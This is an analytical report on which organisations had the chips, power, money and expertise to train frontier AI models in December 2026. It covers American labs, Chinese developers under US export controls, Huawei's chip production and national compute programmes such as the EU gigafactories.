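1. It has enough chips in connected clusters. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for three months, and OpenAI used roughly 250,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Experiments need several times as much computing again.
2. It has already secured the power, because a new grid connection can take years.
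3. It can pay for several years of work. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, three years of computing for research and training would cost about $36 billion.
4. Its team has trained large models before.
5. It has a recent model that competes with the best.

Chips, power, money and people make a frontier model possible, but only a recent model shows that a company can use them well. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) might already meet the standard of being no more than a year behind the best developers, which is looser than competing with them.

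### Computing capacity in December 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
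| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38–51% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running worldwide. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Even SpaceXAI had more than twelve times the H100e needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, although each company used part of its compute to serve users.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the electrical capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, and calculates how many of each type the power could run. As a check, it converts OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100e. The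 two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power only 384,000.

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity for 2025. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. A competitor is hardly a neutral source, so Epoch AI used a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumed that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The average came to 865 H100e per megawatt:

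1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a smaller fleet. The bill was $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts Anthropic's power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total of around a million is plausible.

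SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were at two well-documented sites near Memphis. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first part of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Smaller sites and rented chips probably added 61,000. The documentation's total is slightly higher, at 635,000, because it allows for a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's next cluster was already running.

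The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Their parent companies' chip purchases are fairly well known, but not how each company divides the chips between frontier AI and everything else. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e in operation. Its chief financial officer said that about half of its AI computing served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

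3.42 million × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The two guessed percentages could easily be wrong, and DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the total. Similarly, Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation but used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The estimate assigns about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, based partly on figures from SemiAnalysis and offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

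### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI passes all five tests. Its Abilene site alone could hold four clusters the size of Astra's. Epoch AI expects the company's planned spending of $50 billion to more than triple its capacity in 2026, which would give it over 5 million H100e by the end of the year. Money is its weakest point, because its operating losses exceed its revenue.

Anthropic also passes, with a larger cash inflow and fewer chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company should have more than 3.5 GW this year and aims to double that in 2027. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, 3.5 GW would power about 3 million H100e, and newer chips would raise the figure. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cited higher forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2026. In October, Parekh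 (2026) still gave 5 GW for Anthropic in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, and has signed dozens of smaller contracts.

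Several of these suppliers also compete with their customers. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies could favor their own models when they set prices or allocate computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and earn money by reselling its models, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* points out. Withholding chips from Anthropic would hurt their own investments, which makes a sudden cut-off unlikely. Google could still give DeepMind first pick of its newest chips.

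A more ordinary risk is that rented capacity arrives late. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that by September both developers were looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects were behind schedule. In upstate New York, one of Anthropic's builders had to compete for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. A 30-megawatt data centre can power about 11,000 Grace Blackwell chips, or 28,000 H100e, which is useful for serving customers or running experiments but too little for a frontier training run.

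Anthropic is trying to depend less on its suppliers. Its software can move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can use whatever is available. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that partners run for it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* puts the payments on one group of five-year leases at $125.2 billion. Anthropic would need the cloud companies that sell rival models less, though it would still not own the buildings or the power connections.

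### Google DeepMind

Google is the only frontier company that designs its own chips, owns its data centres and pays for them from an older business. None of its sites is among the five largest by power, but this doesn't seem to be a serious handicap, because Google has trained a Gemini model across neighbouring buildings.

DeepMind has to share these chips with the rest of Google. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and also needs chips for search and advertising. It has even started renting chips from SpaceX, taking 110,000 from October 2026 for $920 million a month.

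In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* described DeepMind as behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents but "definitely not out of the race". TechCentral.ie wrote in the autumn that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all failed to keep a model on top for long. DeepMind therefore passes the fifth test, though less clearly than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI had the chips for a frontier model and rented many of them to a competitor. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It needed them urgently because it had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Musk had called Anthropic's AI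 "misanthropic and evil" three months before the announcement.

Under the first agreements, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The companies then expanded the deal several times. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under the current terms once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter.

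Google's contract with SpaceX gives a rough idea of how many chips Anthropic would get. Google's 110,000 chips are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, so it pays around $4.50 per H100e per hour. At the same price, Anthropic would get about 940,000 H100e for $3.1 billion a month. The start-up Reflection AI pays SpaceX another $150 million a month, enough for about 46,000 H100e. SpaceX would then be renting out nearly 1.3 million H100e. Colossus 1 and 2 had about 1.75 million in late November, which would leave SpaceXAI with roughly half a million, slightly less than it had a year before.

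This estimate is sensitive to the price, and SpaceX is still building. Its capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.7 GW in the year to September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*, and it was aiming for 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of December. SpaceXAI could therefore end the year with well over half a million.

Even half a million H100e is enough for a training run the size of Astra's. SpaceX's problem is its Grok models, which KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* describes as overshadowed by those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article also reports that most of SpaceX's $7.6 billion in third-quarter AI revenue came from renting out computing. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX had presented developing models and renting out computing as compatible, since it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while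 renting capacity to Anthropic.

Training a model on 250,000 H100e for 90 days means giving up about $2.4 billion in rent at the price Google pays. If the model would attract few customers, renting the chips to Anthropic is more profitable.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can give 90 days' notice to end one of their chip rental agreements from January 2027 and the other from March, so SpaceX could take its chips back between April and June. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) warns that this could happen before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives, because some of that capacity depends on suppliers that still have to raise money.

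Neither company has announced plans to end the deal. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that, according to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, the rental would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that he expected the opposite, and later said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW. Anthropic has not confirmed that it wants more, and Musk has an interest in making demand for his data centres look strong.

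### Meta

Meta is the clearest evidence that compute alone isn't enough to build the best models. At the end of 2025 it owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented and nearly twice what Anthropic used, yet its models trailed those of both companies.

This is partly because Meta needed many of its chips for advertising and recommendations. But in late 2024 it also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, then trained its biggest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on only 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Meta never released the model, and a shortage of chips can't explain that failure. Better data, algorithms or decisions about what to train might have helped more than additional chips.

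Meta responded by spending heavily on hiring. In 2025 it recruited researchers from its competitors and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. It also signed contracts to rent more compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Its Prometheus site in Ohio could now hold three clusters the size of Astra's.

Meta therefore passes the tests for chips, power and funding, and its staff have trained large models. In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* still described it as trying to catch up. But most of the hiring had happened less than a year earlier, which is a short time to rebuild a research programme, and the description doesn't cover models Meta has released since.

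### Companies with some of the ingredients

Microsoft and Amazon could afford a frontier programme more easily than OpenAI can. They own large data centres, and their older businesses bring in most of the money to build more. Both also train their own models. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, a text model it announced in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s, less than half the number Meta used for Behemoth. Amazon has sold its Nova models since late 2024.

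Outsiders know little about how much computing either company now gives its own researchers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* says that both efforts may have quite a lot of compute. Neither company has produced a model that competes for the top position. They need one less than OpenAI does, because their cloud customers can already buy other developers' models from them. If they kept more chips for themselves, they would have fewer to rent to Anthropic and OpenAI.

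Nvidia has the money to train a frontier model, and it could keep some of the chips it now sells. Its researchers have already trained large models, including the open-weight Nemotron series. But it lacks data centres on the scale of the hyperscalers', so it would have to rent its own chips back from its customers. It would also compete with the companies that buy most of its products.

Apple has plenty of money too, but in January 2026 it announced that the next generation of its models would be based on Gemini, which is made by its competitor Google. Apple develops smaller models for its own devices, and nothing it has published suggests that it has trained a model at the leaders' scale.

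The newer companies have people with the right experience but comparatively little money. Former leaders of OpenAI founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, which would pay for three months of research and training at the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first large round, enough for two months at that rate.

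These companies may be able to reach the frontier on a smaller budget than Anthropic's. A start-up with few users can put nearly all of its computing into research, and a new method might need much less computing. But by the end of 2025 there was little public evidence that either Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines could do this. Safe Superintelligence had released no model, and Thinking Machines' first product was a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models.

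Reflection AI has come closest to securing the chips. It may be getting about 46,000 H100e from SpaceX, just enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months if it uses them for nothing else. The rent is $1.8 billion a year, so the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025 would have covered about 13 months, leaving nothing for salaries.

### The field in December 2026

A rich company could realistically reach the frontier in two years, since xAI did something similar. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 it had trained Grok-3, which used the most training compute of any model in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It had no established research programme, but it could raise billions of dollars and get power quickly. Success isn't assured, though, since Meta fell behind despite having more chips, more money and an older research team than xAI.

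The placements of Microsoft and Amazon are the least certain. They could reach the frontier by the end of 2028 if they gave their own researchers enough chips or bought a developer, but they may decide that renting out the chips pays better. The table leaves out Chinese developers, which face export controls, and smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

| Position in December 2026 | Organisation | Main weakness or missing ingredient |
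|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | OpenAI | Large losses and rented computing |
| | Anthropic | Rented computing, some of it on short notice |
| | Google DeepMind | Shares chips with Google's other businesses |
| Able to reach it by about the end of 2028 | SpaceXAI | No recent leading model, and most of its parent's chips rented out |
| | Meta | No recent leading model as of May 2026 |
| | Microsoft | No leading model of its own |
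| | Amazon | No leading model of its own |
| Lacking a key ingredient | Nvidia | Large data centres of its own |
| | Apple | Experience of training at the largest scale |
| | Safe Superintelligence | Several years of funding at the leaders' rate |
| | Thinking Machines | Several years of funding at the leaders' rate |
| | Reflection AI | Enough chips for experiments as well as a large run |

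## Chinese developers under chip export controls

China's best-known AI developers fall into two groups. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large internet companies that can pay for AI with profits from other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller and mainly develop models. Above all, they lack chips. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint.

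ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the whole country had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimate adds up four sources:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
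| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A colleague independently estimated the total from the computing that China's models need and got nearly the same result. The ranges are wide, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### What the United States allows

As of December 2026, American companies with a licence may sell Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it there. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips still may not be sold to China.

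The controls began in October 2022 with a ban on Nvidia's A100 and anything better. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, and the United States banned those a year later. Nvidia then released the H20, which had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but enough memory bandwidth to run models well for users. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before sales stopped in April 2025.

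President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the importer pays a 25% tariff when they pass through the country.

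In July, a Commerce Department official described the quantity of Nvidia H200 chips exported to China as very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

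Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has also restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. At least for now, the Chinese government is keeping a large supply of chips from its developers. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong until they were allowed into the mainland. That is enough for 14 clusters that could each perform 10^26 FLOP in three months.

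### Renting abroad

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result. ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips starts from known projects, the most important being a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered projects. The four big American cloud companies would not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

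The time data takes to travel to and from China probably doesn't prevent developers from using these overseas chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, and engineers can supervise the run from anywhere. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The United States is now closing this route. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the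 limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP requires 43,000 H100s. To stay under the limit, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over at least 57 data centres with no links between them, which would make pretraining impractically slow.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned customers. Nvidia has stopped server makers such as Dell from delivering to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, although one cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply.

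A court might still limit the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to tell cloud companies that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules. The department had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing powers.

### Smuggling

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had done so. The Justice Department is investigating, and Congress is considering two bills that would tighten the controls (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges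 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

The number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate of 140,000 chips from the think tank CNAS, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a simulation with 200,000 random draws of the unknown quantities, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, and cases that remain secret could raise it much further.

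Smuggled chips may also be less useful for training than their number suggests. Nvidia won't service them, and a large cluster needs frequent repairs.

### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Huawei leads China's AI chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia, but that their combined computing power will equal only 880,000 H100 equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% using the top of Epoch's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output varied widely, from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to 805,000 in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

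Huawei's chips are slower partly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that defects leave fewer than 50% of SMIC's dies working, compared with 90% at TSMC.

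A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 40% of 665 mm² dies work, the same defect rate would leave about 58% of 400 mm² dies working. Huawei shrank its dies by roughly this much between its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and the new Ascend 950, probably so that more of them would work. The 950 is therefore slower than its predecessor and has only half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because TSMC had made many of them for it in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. McGuire puts the number at nearly three million.

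High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks before the United States banned sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. Of the rest, 430,000 use HBM stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

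Epoch also worked out how far Huawei would trail if it had only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte to widen to 9 times:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's gap with Nvidia shrinks almost sevenfold in memory supply but only halves in total computing power. In 2028, Huawei would make chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it could smuggle in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

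The forecast depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increasing its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch estimates that China would produce chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Software is another problem. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, crashes more often and has worse documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

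Huawei uses these chips in its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e, mainly from satellite images of its cooling equipment and reports about its chips. In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, or about 5.5% using the higher figure for Colossus 2 from later that month. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

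Horinger is still big enough for a serious training run. If Huawei could connect all the chips there and run them at 30% of peak speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. An American developer can do the same run and still have many times that number of chips left for experiments and customers.

### Training on Chinese chips

The best-documented large run on domestic chips comes from Meituan, a company known for food delivery. In June 2026, it disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether that was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on over 35 trillion tokens:

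6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP

Meituan did not name the chip but said that it had less memory than an H800, so it could not have been one of Huawei's newer models and was probably the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculated that the run would take 50,000 such chips about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation and allowing for failures.

Meituan's account is consistent, and outside tests confirm that LongCat is a competent model, though well short of the best. But Meituan has not published the length of the run, the utilisation or the time lost to failures, and there is no independent evidence for its statement that the run never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the 910B, the 50,000 chips amount to only about 17,000 H100 equivalents.

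DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is less clear. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the company had used them for some of the training. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, founder Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that this many Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its reinforcement learning. Nothing shows that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

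That division of labour makes sense because, by Cunningham's estimate, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when generating text, but eight to ten in pretraining.

Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that Z.ai has finished building a one-gigawatt site and switched part of it on. The person didn't name the chip supplier or say how much was running. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Z.ai is unlikely to get that many chips soon, because ByteDance, Alibaba and others want them too. The site may well have a gigawatt of power, but its computing capacity is probably far smaller than that implies.

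### Plenty of electricity, too little revenue

McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in almost everything AI needs, including electricity generation, except chips. Cheap and plentiful power helps because Chinese chips need more of it for the same amount of computing. The Chinese site at Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100e, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2 in the United States, based on Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2.

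But extra power plants can't make up for a shortage of chips. At Horinger's efficiency, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 GW. China's developers could probably power several times as many chips as they can get, while American developers wait years for grid connections. China's power advantage may matter more later. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030 if it learns to build advanced lithography machines and American companies run short of power.

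Chinese developers also have much less money. Six leading firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two American companies were earning at a rate of $108 billion a year in the third quarter, which would put the six Chinese firms at about $11 billion, less than Anthropic alone was spending on R&D compute in early 2026.

Investors and profits from other businesses can make up some of the difference. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest round, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can draw on their other profits. But in late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire blames the export controls, because a company that can't buy chips has little reason to build data centres for them. The chip shortage probably also reduces developers' revenue, since they need chips to serve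 customers.

### Do the controls work?

McGuire argues that the export controls work, and that Huawei's weakness proves it. Known Chinese training runs fit this view. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, took about 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train, assuming that it used as much training data as LongCat. That is a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025. McGuire also calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

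Others think the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Every developer that has to use Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, and Huawei gains a customer that might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Epoch's production figures contradict that claim.

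Both effects could be real, with the first stronger now and the second stronger later. It is also hard to know how much the controls have contributed to the growth of China's chip industry, because the government had already identified AI hardware as a weakness in 2017. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s in Hong Kong suggests that it would promote domestic chips even if the United States lifted every restriction.

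Over the next two years, CXMT's output will be the most useful evidence of the controls' effect. If CXMT is making 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028 and most of the memory works, Huawei's main bottleneck will have eased about as fast as Epoch expects. If CXMT reaches that level a year or two earlier, the case that the controls are backfiring will be much stronger.

If DeepSeek or Moonshot pretrained its best model entirely on Chinese chips while it could still get Nvidia chips, and published the utilisation and the time lost to failures, that would show that domestic hardware had become good enough to choose. So far, developers have mostly turned to domestic hardware because they had no alternative.

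The end of large-scale renting will test the opposite view. If the new rule holds, Chinese developers could lose access to as much as a third of their computing power after February 2027. If their models then fall further behind American ones, the controls were probably holding them back. If the gap stays the same, either computing power matters less than McGuire believes or Chinese developers are still obtaining the chips.

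## Governments, smaller companies and training over the internet

Outside the large American and Chinese companies, the most likely newcomers are governments, smaller independent developers, and networks that pool scattered chips over the internet. Any of them would need about 43,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for three months to perform 10^26 FLOP, plus several times that much compute for experiments.

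### National programmes

Most public AI computing systems are small or not yet built. In the table, each Nvidia Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e. The figures for the last five countries come from 2025 announcements by their governments or suppliers.

| Programme | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU: seven gigafactories | 220,000 H100e at first, 600,000 later | Bidding still open |
| UAE: first part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW, or about 185,000 H100e | Almost finished in October 2026 |
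| Saudi Arabia: Humain's latest order, first batch | 15,000 H100e | Due by the end of 2026 |
| United States: Solstice | 250,000 H100e | Announced in October 2025 |
| South Korea: government share of Nvidia order | 125,000 H100e | Announced in October 2025 |
| India: subsidised pool | 38,000 chips of various types | Open to users in 2025 |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 H100e | Running since January 2025 |
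| UK: Isambard-AI | 5,400 H100e | Running since July 2025 |

The British and Japanese machines would each need around two years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody else used them. India's pool is larger, but many companies and universities share it. The Indian government chose Sarvam, a start-up, to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100s, a tenth of what a run of that size needs.

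The Solstice supercomputer, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would match the cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The US Energy Department wants it for scientific research, not to build a rival to ChatGPT. South Korea wants a national model, and in 2025 it started a competition among five teams to build one. Nvidia promised the country 260,000 chips, but most were for Samsung, Hyundai and other companies, and the five teams have to share the government's portion.

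The EU has the most detailed plan. In July 2026 it invited groups of companies, investors and public bodies to bid for up to seven AI gigafactories. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing agency, EuroHPC JU, requires at least 75,000 H100e for a medium-sized site and at least 100,000 for a large one. JUPITER in Germany, the agency's benchmark for the most powerful existing site, has about 24,000.

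The gigafactories would start much smaller. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives opening minimums of 25,000 H100e for each of four medium sites and 40,000 for each of three large ones. At those minimums, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100e in total, fewer than OpenAI used for Astra. At full size they would have 600,000, about as many as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

The EU has secured only €1 billion of its planned €5 billion contribution to AI gigafactories, and the rest depends on a budget that starts in 2028. National governments would match the €5 billion. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission also hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. The €30 billion total is close to what Anthropic would spend on computing for research and training in three years at its early-2026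 rate, but the EU would divide it among seven sites.

The bidding deadline was originally 12 November. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that member states asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. In early November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. It later extended the large-site deadline to 30 December, according to El Derecho, and the Commission expects to pick winners early in 2027. If the winners take the full 18 months allowed for the first phase and 12 for the expansion, their sites will reach full size in the second half of 2029. By then, even if the largest runs grow only as fast as chip sales, a run like Astra's will need nearly 4 million H100e.

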